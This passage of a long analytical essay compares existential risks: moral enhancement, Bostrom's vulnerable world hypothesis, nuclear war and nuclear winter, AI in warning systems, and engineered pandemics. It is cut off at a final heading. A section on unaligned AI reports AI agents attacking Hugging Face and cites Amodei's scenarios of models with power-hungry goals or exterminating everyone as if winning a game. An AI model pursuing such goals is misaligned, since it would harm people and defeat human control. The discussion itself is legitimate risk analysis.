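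According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014), moral enhancement would need a worldwide institution with strict principles, and if people are as morally deficient as the argument for it requires, their deficiencies will influence those principles. Savulescu and Persson concede the difficulty but reply that the situation is desperate enough to investigate the idea anyway.

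Harris also argues that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct, and that law and public disapproval have greatly reduced racism over the past century without any medical treatment. He thinks cleverer people would be better at finding solutions and would not have to wait for people to become morally better. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that putting moral enhancement first could delay the research it depends on. Persson and Savulescu say they would speed up that research, not stop it, and direct some of it towards moral enhancement. Their answer is consistent, but it means accepting more danger now for a remedy that may never work.

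### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom raises a similar worry without assuming that people are worse than they are. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

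Bostrom's main illustration starts from 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb from it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because others would have discovered it, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city, and then somebody else would have destroyed another. In Bostrom's view, humanity escaped this by luck, because nuclear weapons happened to be difficult to make.

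The hypothesis itself is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define this condition:

- **Weak preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- **Weak global governance.** No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
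- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Only the last feature concerns human traits. How much it matters depends on what kind of technology comes out of the urn, and Bostrom distinguishes four vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerability | Example | Who brings about the devastation | Motives required |
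|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | "Easy nukes", bombs anyone can make | Individuals or small groups | Rare and destructive |
| Type-2a | "Safe first strike", where attacking first pays | A few powerful actors, usually states | Ordinary, such as fear of attack |
| Type-2b | "Worse global warming" | Very many people, each doing slight damage | Ordinary, such as saving money |
| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that converts the planet into another form of matter | Whoever first uses the technology | None that are harmful, only bad luck |

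Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His definition of devastation covers any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people today. Humanity could recover from that, so someone could accept the hypothesis and still think the chance of extinction is tiny.

### Multiplying access by willingness

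In the "easy nukes" case, the expected number of attempts a year is the number of people with access to a weapon times the share of them willing to try using it that year. If 10,000 people have access and one in a million is willing, that is 0.01 attempts a year, or about one a century. If 10 million people have access and human nature stays the same, it is 10 attempts a year.

| People with access | One in a million willing | One in two million willing | One in a billion willing |
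|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 a year | 0.005 a year | 0.00001 a year |
| 10 million | 10 a year | 5 a year | 0.01 a year |

This is the best argument for the human-traits claim, but it also shows the claim's main weakness. A trait so rare that nobody would notice it among 10,000 people becomes a constant threat among 10 million. But the whole increase comes from wider access. Moral enhancement would have to make willingness a thousand times rarer to offset it.

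Halving the number of willing people may help even less than the table suggests. Suppose 1,000 such people have a new weapon, and nobody knows whether devastating civilisation would take one of them or thousands. If each tenfold range is equally likely, three of the ranges put civilisation in danger: 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. Cutting the number of willing people to 500 removes only about a third of the probability in the last range, so the total risk falls by 10%. If a million people were willing, halving their number would reduce the risk by 5%. Bostrom thinks reductions of about this size are more plausible than anything near a half.

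The figure of one in a million is a guess. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction and could not be deterred, but nobody has measured this. People with the skills to build a weapon are also not a random sample, since years of training and employers' checks may filter out some of the most dangerous. The formula also needs a yearly rate. If one in a million means that 10 people out of 10 million will try once in their lives, the world faces 10 attempts over several decades rather than 10 every year.

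Most attempts would also fail. If one in a hundred succeeded, 10 attempts a year would give a 10% chance of success in the first year and 63% over a decade. If only 10,000 people had access, the chance over a decade would be 0.1%. Success could mean destroying a city or killing a billion people, depending on the weapon. The calculation covers deliberate destruction by individuals, so it applies much better to engineered pathogens than to nuclear arsenals, which a few governments control.

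### Whether the claim explains unaligned AI

The claim that the danger comes from human traits fits unaligned AI less well than it fits nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the fatal goal would be the AI's own and would come from its training. That could happen without anyone being cruel or tribal, just as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company wanting them to.

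Even if every AI developer were kind, patient and impartial, the technical problem would remain. They would probably move more slowly and test more, but they could still be wrong about a system they had every reason to trust, which would be a Type-0 disaster. Bostrom gives an example of how easily experts miss things. In 1954, American physicists calculated that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would release as much energy as 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released the equivalent of 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

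AI models might still acquire human traits from their training data. Amodei writes that models absorb a vast range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they learn from, and that later training seems to select among these more than it creates a new goal. He suggests that a model might have a power-hungry personality, as some people do, or might imitate stories in which AI rebels. If so, human nature could supply part of the fatal goal. But Amodei's other examples look much less human. In one, a model concludes that it is playing a video game in which it wins by exterminating everyone else. A long list of strange possibilities is a reason to call these systems unpredictable, but it is weak evidence that the danger comes from inherited human vices.

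The claim better explains why people are racing to build such systems. Competition for money, status and national advantage rewards speed, and leaders who care mostly about their own company or country have less reason to slow down for everyone else's sake.

But well-meaning people can also end up in a race. Bostrom imagines that the scientists building the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1% chance that it would ignite the atmosphere and end all life, and that they needed ten more years to settle the question. They would badly have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and might have decided that a 1% risk was better than a Nazi monopoly on the bomb. An AI developer who believes a rival is less careful is in much the same position, and the more the developer cares about humanity, the stronger the temptation to finish first.

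Whether human traits cause the race depends on what counts as a trait. Ordinary self-interest and fear do cause it, but they also cause nearly everything else people do, so blaming them explains very little. A race can start without faults such as cruelty, tribalism or greed. Group loyalty falls somewhere between these two kinds of trait. Bostrom notes that a safe first strike would be far less alarming if the two powers regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do, which suggests that mistrust between groups contributes to the danger even when each side acts reasonably.

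Better motives would help most when the outcome depends on only a few people. Persuading the leaders of a handful of states or companies to trust one another is very hard, but much easier than reforming every would-be mass murderer among 8 billion people. Modest improvements do little when the outcome depends on the choices of billions. Bostrom guesses that at least half the population would take a harmful action that saved each of them less than 1% of a year's income. If people became twice as altruistic and refused until the saving reached 2%, this would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1% and 2%.

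### Nuclear restraint as a test

The past eighty years suggest that fixed human traits and powerful weapons are not enough to cause disaster. Rules, inspections and expectations changed in that time without any change in human nature. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and scholars use the term "nuclear taboo" for the strong expectation that none will. According to Bostrom, only nine states have nuclear weapons and no other group is known to have had one, partly because of international treaties. The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and governments have since dismantled most of them.

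Persson and Savulescu unintentionally supply more evidence of this kind. They remark that pilots, doctors and chefs have the power to kill hundreds of people, and that laws and security measures discourage them from misusing it. They also describe the eradication of smallpox between 1967 and 1977, which required a programme that reached every country, including the worst governed. They use this example to show how much harder it is to protect people than to infect them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both took part in the programme during the Cold War, and their people had the same evolved psychology as everyone else.

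The psychologist Steven Pinker offers a broader version of this reply. He links the decline of many kinds of violence in the second half of the twentieth century to improvements in abstract reasoning, which helps people see beyond their own point of view. Persson and Savulescu accept that reason may have been the main force behind this decline. They answer that a selfish person could just as well use reason to decide to rob an injured stranger, so reason must be combined with some sympathy. That is fair, but most people already have some sympathy. If reasoning and institutions can put that sympathy to better use, medical treatment becomes less urgent.

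This history doesn't show that institutions are reliable, and Bostrom draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. Getting rid of all or most nuclear weapons would have greatly reduced a danger that both sides recognised and saved more than $10 trillion, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Luck may also partly explain why war was avoided, since some of the crises and false alarms came close to causing one.

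The record also comes from an unusually favourable case. Fissile material is scarce, expensive and detectable, so a few governments have been able to keep nuclear weapons from almost everyone else. Institutions limited access and did not need to make anyone less willing to use the weapons. Controlling a technology that used common materials and spread by download would be much harder. Bostrom thinks that stabilising the world against every kind of vulnerability would take extremely effective policing and strong global governance, perhaps including continuous surveillance of everyone. He also acknowledges that such powers could protect a despotic regime or lock the whole world into one bad ideology. A permanent tyranny of that kind would itself be an existential catastrophe.

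### Whether traits imply a short time scale

Human traits that have barely changed in 150,000 years cannot by themselves explain why a disaster should come in the next ten. Any predicted date has to be based on changes in technology. Suppose 10,000 people have access to a technology that could cause a disaster, and human nature stays the same, so each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance per year of attempting it. If the number with access stays constant, the chance of at least one attempt reaches 50% in about 69 years. If that number doubles every decade, it takes 25 years, and if it grows tenfold every decade, it takes 12.

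Fixed human traits predict eventual disaster only if dangerous technology remains available and nothing else restrains its use. Like any constant hazard rate, this gives little information about any particular decade. Supporters of the claim therefore differ on timing. Russell and Einstein gave no date, and Ord speaks of centuries. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2011 that perhaps millions of people would gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. Amodei thought in January 2026 that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, but he based this on the speed of AI progress, not on human character.

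A short time scale is also a problem for the remedy Persson and Savulescu propose, because it relies on treatments that do not yet exist and that they expect to work best on children. Even if a safe treatment appeared next year, a child who received it at birth would be nine when the decade in Evan Hubinger's warning ended. Some people hope that AI itself could supply the missing wisdom instead.

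## The case that nuclear war is the danger already in place

Nuclear weapons already exist, and crews on duty could launch them within minutes. People who put nuclear war first argue that it should therefore outrank dangers that depend on technology nobody has invented yet, such as superintelligence. Predictions of an AI catastrophe could prove wrong because progress stalls or because developers solve the technical problem of aligning it, whereas a nuclear war could start today without any new technology.

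A nuclear war that ends civilisation could start without any leader wanting it. One leader would only have to believe mistakenly, perhaps for ten minutes, that the other side had already fired.

### Weapons ready to launch

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Russia and the United States hold about 83% of the usable ones.

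| Status in January 2026 | Warheads |
|---|---|
| All warheads, including retired ones | 12,187 |
| In military stockpiles for potential use | 9,745 |
| Deployed with missiles and aircraft | 4,012 |
| On high alert on ballistic missiles | 2,100 to 2,200 |

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive in half that time or less. Officers need some of that time to confirm the launch and reach their leader. The leader may then have ten minutes or less to decide whether to fire the country's land-based missiles, which cannot be recalled, before incoming warheads destroy them.

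Supporters of deterrence think this readiness has prevented nuclear war, since no attacker could expect to escape retaliation. They may be right about deliberate attacks, but high alert also makes a mistaken launch more likely. Submarines at sea weaken the case for high alert, because they would probably survive a first strike and could retaliate hours or days later.

The long decline in warhead numbers is probably ending. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that usable stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in the year to January 2026. The total, which includes retired warheads, has kept falling since the Cold War only because Russia and the United States dismantled retired warheads faster than they and others deployed new ones. SIPRI expects deployment to start outpacing dismantlement. China now has around 620 warheads and is adding them faster than any other country,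 though even 1,000 would be only about a quarter of the Russian or the American stockpile.

### After New START

New START, a treaty signed in 2010, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no legally binding limit on these weapons for the first time in decades.

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me". But Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States had still not replied when the treaty lapsed. The American government wanted a new agreement that included China, which has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing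 that its arsenal is much smaller.

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they gave no time frame and announced no arms control talks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "woefully insufficient", since the same three countries, with France and Britain, already have a formal dialogue that has produced nothing tangible since 2010. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds yet to speak of renewed arms control dialogue, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному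 разоружению* (2026).

The effect of the treaty's expiry depends on what each side does next. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* judges that both seem poised to deploy more warheads. They could do so fairly quickly by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles. Each side also knows less about the other than it did when inspectors visited, which encourages planning for the worst.

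### The submarine B-59 and other near misses

The best-known near miss took place on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers had cornered B-59, a Soviet diesel submarine, in the Atlantic, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo about two-thirds as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. They dropped small practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but the crew had apparently never heard of it. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat, the air was foul, parts of the boat were hotter than 45 °C, and the crew could not contact Moscow.

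Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on B-59, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun on the surface and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer of the submarine brigade who happened to be aboard, helped calm Savitsky, and B-59 surfaced.

Other submariners have disputed this story. In Arkhipov's own account, the worst moment came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead firing their guns, which the captain could easily have mistaken for an attack. In either version, the decision was up to exhausted men who had the wrong information for a few minutes. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), an essay by the physicist Max Tegmark, argues that without Arkhipov and a few others like him, a global nuclear war might already have happened.

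Warning systems have also failed many times. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) describes how American computers reported a Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty on 5 October 1960 because a radar in Greenland had picked up its own echo from the Moon. On 9 November 1979 an operator mistakenly loaded a tape that simulated an attack. Between 1977 and 1984 there were 1,152 false alarms, roughly one every two and a half days.

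The 1,152 alarms were less dangerous than their number suggests. If each had carried a 1% chance of starting a war, the chance of avoiding war would have been about one in 100,000, so staff must have dismissed nearly all of them easily. But an average risk of one in a thousand would still have left a 32% chance of avoiding war, so we can't rule out a risk of that size. A few cases like B-59 probably account for most of the danger.

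### Estimating the yearly chance

The simplest estimate uses only the 81 years since Nagasaki, in which no nuclear weapon has been used in war. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a rate from a record with no events, adds one imaginary year with the event and one without it, which gives 1/83, or 1.2% a year. Another accepted method adds half a year of each, which gives 0.6%. The record is so short that the arbitrary choice between these methods can halve the estimate. Both figures are for any use of a nuclear weapon in war, including a single small one.

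A different approach breaks the path to war into stages. Martin Hellman, an engineer best known for his work in cryptography, did this in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) for wars that grow out of a crisis like that of 1962:

- He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off such a crisis, or 6% a year.
- He put the chance that one of them becomes a full crisis at one in three.
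- He put the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon between 10% and 50%.
- He put the chance that this first use leads to full-scale war between 10% and 50% as well.

Multiplying the low figures gives 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02% a year. The high figures give 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year. At a constant rate, the risk over a century would be 2% using the low figures and 39% using the high ones. The results differ only because of the estimates for the last two stages, where the evidence is thinnest because no crisis between nuclear powers has ever reached them. Hellman also left out other routes to war, such as a false alarm in quiet times, so his range underestimates the total risk.

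In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed nuclear experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. It asked them how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters.

| Basis of the estimate | Event | Chance per year |
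|---|---|---|
| 81 years without nuclear use | Any use in war | 0.6% to 1.2% |
| Hellman's chain | Full-scale war from a crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Median expert | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Median superforecaster | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

Some of this spread exists because the estimates cover different events, and a single detonation is much more likely than a war that kills 10 million people. Much of the rest comes from how people interpret the near misses. One analyst concludes from B-59 that luck saved the world, while another concludes that officers refuse to start a nuclear war even under extreme pressure. Both rely on the same facts, so more archival work is unlikely to settle which is right.

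Estimates also change with the news. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper about AI progress that treats war as a possible interruption, collected forecasts from the autumn of 2022, when Russia was making nuclear threats over Ukraine. On 4 October the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that nuclear war would spread beyond Ukraine within a year at 1.6%. Three days later Tegmark put the chance of an imminent global nuclear war at 17%. The prediction market Hypermind gave an 11% chance of a hostile nuclear detonation within two months, equivalent to 50% over a year if the danger had stayed that high.

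No detonation followed, but that is only weak evidence against any one forecast, because an event with an 11% chance usually doesn't happen. Prediction markets have a weakness here, because a trader who correctly bets on a global nuclear war is unlikely to collect. An annual probability of 0.05% to 0.5% seems reasonable for a war that kills tens of millions, which is roughly 0.5% to 5% over a decade.

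### From burning cities to famine

Blast, burns and radiation would kill people in and around the targets. Nuclear winter might kill far more people elsewhere. Smoke from burning cities could cool the planet, and the cooling could then cause crops to fail.

A nuclear explosion sets fires over a wide area at once. In a dense city these can merge into a firestorm, as they did at Hiroshima. The rising hot air draws in wind from every side and carries smoke upwards. The most important part of the smoke is soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. The warmed air rises and lifts the soot further. Rain would wash out soot near the ground within days or weeks, but there is no rain in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 km up, so soot that gets there can stay for years.

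Scientists observed this lifting in 2017, when smoke from Canadian forest fires rose from 12 km to 23 km within two months as the sun heated it. Satellites could still track the smoke after eight months. It weighed only about 0.3 million tonnes, and very little of it was black carbon.

Winds would spread the soot around the globe. Less sunlight would reach the ground, so the surface would cool, less water would evaporate and less rain would fall. In simulations of the largest wars, summer temperatures fall below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Crops fail well before it gets that cold, because a few degrees of cooling shortens the growing season and one frost at the wrong time can destroy a harvest.

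Xia and colleagues followed this chain through to food supplies in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*. They took six amounts of soot, five from wars between India and Pakistan and one from a war between Russia, the United States and their allies. They simulated maize, rice, soybeans, spring wheat and sea fishing under each. Four of the six show the range:

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year two |
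|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest case, calories from the world's main crops fell by about 7% over the first five years. In the largest, they fell by about 90% three to four years after the war.

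For the last column, Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade would stop and that each country would give as many people as possible just enough food to survive, leaving none for everyone else. The column is therefore not a direct forecast of deaths. Real governments might share food less efficiently, and then more people would starve. But some trade might continue, and the paper left out measures such as planting hardier crops, building greenhouses or growing food from seaweed. Even in the worst row, well over a billion people would have food, so famine on this scale would not by itself cause extinction.

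The largest scenario also needs more warheads than all the nuclear-armed states combined now have deployed, and nearly all of them would have to explode over places that burn well. Total stockpiles are big enough, but a war that ended early or concentrated on missile silos in open country would produce much less smoke.

### How much soot would rise

The most serious scientific dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fire from one 15-kiloton bomb in detail and scaled it up to a war with 100 of them. Only a small fraction of the soot rose high enough to last, and they found little effect on the climate. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and his colleagues replied that the simulated district, a suburb of Atlanta, had far less to burn than a crowded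 Indian or Pakistani city, and that the simulation stopped too early. The Los Alamos group defended its result.

Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, simulated fires in a range of cities in 2020. When there was little fuel on the ground, most of the smoke stayed low and soon washed out, but when there was a lot, it reached the stratosphere and cooled the planet for several years, much as Robock's group had predicted. The cooling therefore depends on how much burnable material modern cities contain and how completely it would burn, and nobody has measured either well.

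This dispute matters most for small wars. If a war with 4,400 weapons sent up only a tenth of the expected soot, that would still be 15 million tonnes, close to the amount in the scenario where 926 million people run out of food. A tenth of the soot expected from a war with 100 small weapons would be half a million tonnes, which probably wouldn't cause a global famine.

Recent work has reduced the uncertainty about crop losses more than the uncertainty about how much soot the fires would produce. A 2025 study by Shi and colleagues at Penn State simulated maize at more than 38,000 locations and found that yearly production would fall by 7% with about 5 million tonnes of soot and by 80% with 165 million. Ozone damage, which would let in more ultraviolet light, could increase the larger loss to 87%. These results agree well with Xia's, but they assume the amount of soot rather than estimate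 it. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found large uncertainties at every stage, from the choice of targets to the response of societies. A United Nations panel of scientists is due to report on the subject in 2027.

### Whether the danger has grown since 2020

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord wrote that war between great powers within the decade seemed almost unthinkable. By early 2024 he had concluded that nuclear risk had risen, for three reasons. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to fighting each other, although not as close as in 1962. New START was due to expire with no replacement in sight, and he thought arsenals would probably grow. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped funding it.

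Events since then mostly support him. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, although SIPRI adds that both countries took steps to avoid escalation. New START did expire, and that day the United Nations warned that the risk of nuclear use was the highest in decades, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *New START*. These events don't give us a new estimate of the yearly risk, and a doubling of that risk would be very hard to detect because there has never been a nuclear exchange.

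The Doomsday Clock is the most famous attempt to express the danger in one figure. On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved it from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) attributes the change partly to the three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers in 2025, the arms race among the major powers and the coming end of New START. It also cites climate change, AI, the decline of American public health and the possible creation of "mirror life", synthetic bacteria that might escape natural controls.

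The Doomsday Clock represents a committee's judgement, and its seconds don't correspond to any probability or length of time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls it a metaphor and, in answers to readers that Transcend reposted, says it is "not a forecasting tool". The artist Martyl Langsdorf set it at seven minutes to midnight in 1947, a somewhat arbitrary choice according to Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock*, and it did not move during the Cuban missile crisis. The committee has considered climate change only since 2007, so settings from the 1950s and 2026 reflect different dangers. The 2026 setting is good evidence that a group of well-informed people is more worried than before, but it doesn't show how much of that worry is about nuclear war.

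### AI in warning and command systems

Military use of AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no AI system has goals of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) examines how this might happen, mostly through AI's effect on what people believe and how fast they act.

An AI system might misread its data, and officers might be unable to find out why it reached its conclusion. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was false. An officer in the same position today might defer to a system that is usually right, especially under time pressure. The Federation of American Scientists adds that people who rely on such a system for years may lose the skill to check it.

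A simple calculation shows why Petrov's scepticism was sensible and would still be needed with a better machine. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. False alarms would then outnumber real ones by about ten to one, so an alarm would have only a 9% chance of being real. An officer who acted on the alarm because the system was described as "99% accurate" would probably start a war by mistake. During a crisis a real attack is more likely, so the officer has more reason to believe the alarm, which makes a false one more dangerous.

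The Federation of American Scientists considers speed the most important effect. If AI lets one side analyse signals and choose targets faster, the other will feel pressure to match it, and both will have less time to consult and check. AI could also connect kinds of conflict that used to be more separate. A system that picks targets for an ordinary air strike might select a radar or command post that the enemy also uses for its nuclear forces, and the enemy might take the strike as the start of a nuclear attack. Once missiles or aircraft have moved in response, leaders may find it hard to back down even after learning the first signal was wrong.

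All of this is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from reasoning, historical analogy and workshops with more than 300 participants, and the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that the empirical base is thin. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, helped to fund the work. AI could also reduce the danger by identifying false alarms, such as those set off by a moonrise or a training tape. Its net effect probably depends on whether governments use the time it saves to check warnings or to act sooner.

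Governments have started to discuss limits on AI's role in nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders meeting at the Vatican in July 2026 warned that AI was rapidly eroding human control over such decisions. Before the Shenzhen summit, Russian, Chinese and American negotiators discussed a shared commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), but the declaration as The Korea Times described it contained no such commitment. Much of the risk would remain even if a human had to give the launch order, because that person could still be relying on an AI system's mistaken report of an attack.

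## The case that engineered pandemics are the nearer danger

The scarcity of fissile material has helped keep nuclear weapons in the hands of a few governments. People who put engineered pandemics first argue that biology has no such bottleneck, because its tools get cheaper every year, the knowledge can be shared as text and data, and pathogens replicate themselves. On this view an engineered pandemic, like nuclear war, could happen without superintelligence, and it may be harder to prevent than nuclear war because it doesn't take a government to start one.

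### A weapon that copies itself

A bomb does its damage where it explodes, so killing ten times as many people takes roughly ten times as many bombs. The number of people a contagious disease kills depends little on how much of it is released, because each infected person can infect others. If cases doubled every week and nothing slowed them, one infection would become 8 billion in 33 weeks. Real outbreaks slow down well before that, partly because people start avoiding one another. Even so, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) notes that the 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people and that smallpox killed perhaps ten times as many in the twentieth century, though neither was a weapon.

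Evolution tends to work against the worst combinations of traits, since a disease that kills its hosts quickly often has less time to spread. Some diseases kill nearly everyone who goes untreated, and others reach more than 95% of a population, but no known disease does both and also resists medical countermeasures. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry that biotechnology could combine these traits.

Reading the first human genome took 13 years and more than $500 million. By 2019, reading one took under an hour and cost less than $1,000. Reading DNA is much easier than designing a pathogen, so these figures don't measure the cost of making a weapon. But Toby Ord points out that people with less skill and more basic laboratories can repeat the latest breakthroughs in biotechnology soon after they are made. This could put those breakthroughs within reach of groups like Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese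 cult that sought biological weapons to cause human extinction.

An engineered pandemic could start by accident. Smallpox and anthrax have escaped from laboratories, and Ord judged in early 2024 that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether Covid had too.

Governments have also worked on such weapons. The Soviet programme employed about 9,000 scientists and lasted until 1992, two decades after the Biological Weapons Convention banned them entirely. In 2017 the treaty's support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. The equivalent organisation for chemical weapons had a budget of $77 million and more than 450 posts.

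The record of actual attacks is much less frightening. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a review of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, in which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone, five people in all. States used, or may have used, biological weapons 18 times between 1915 and 2000, mostly before the treaty. The case for putting pandemics first therefore depends on the next few decades being more dangerous than the last few.

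### Three ways of estimating the chance of extinction

No engineered pandemic has happened on a scale that would let us calculate a rate, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three indirect methods to estimate the risk. They warn that all three give only rough orders of magnitude.

The simplest estimate comes from a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. Their median estimate was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would.

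Another method starts from research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In 2015, Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of the research is American, to get a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would end in extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation.

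The last method extrapolates from past violence. Deaths in terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, which means that events become rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold rise in deaths. For terrorism with chemical or biological weapons the factor is about three, and the chance that an attack kills more than N people is

N^(−0.5).

The chance that an attack kills 5 billion people comes to about 1 in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that losing 5 billion people would eventually lead to extinction. For war, they used a power-law exponent of 0.41, one new war every two years and the same 10% chance of extinction. They also assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the worst wars.

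| Method | Chance per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 50 (by 2100) |
| Research accidents and misuse | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Power law for terrorism | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Power law for war | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20,000 |

The highest century figure is 12,500 times the lowest. Part of the gap arises because people answering a survey can imagine technology that doesn't exist yet, while the other methods project the past forward. Those methods therefore leave out technology that lets far more people build advanced weapons, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the main source of future risk. But the survey was taken at a conference on global catastrophe, where people are probably more worried than most, and nobody had tested how well they forecast.

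The rest of the gap comes from numbers that nobody has measured. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary". If it were 1 in 100, the top of the research estimate would rise to 1 in 125 per century, not far from the survey's figure. In the power-law estimate, raising the terrorism exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the risk about ninefold, and data on attacks with at most a few thousand casualties can't show that the same curve holds for 5 billion deaths.

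Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that this uncertainty should not reassure us. If we are 99% sure that the lowest figure in the table is right and give the survey the remaining 1%, the weighted average is about 1 in 5,000 per century, more than a hundred times the lowest figure. The reasoning is sound, but it would raise the estimate for almost any disaster that somebody has called likely, so it can't by itself put pandemics ahead of AI or nuclear war.

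The choice of method also decides whether the danger justifies spending for the sake of people alive now. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion over a century to bring the world's health systems up to international standards, and assumed this would cut extinction risk by 1%. If we count all the future people whom extinction would prevent, saving a year of life costs between 12 cents and $1,600. If we discount future years at 5%, it costs $1,300 to $52,000 using the survey and $330,000 to $16 million using the research estimate. Only the range based on the survey compares well with ordinary healthcare in rich countries.

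### What later forecasters thought

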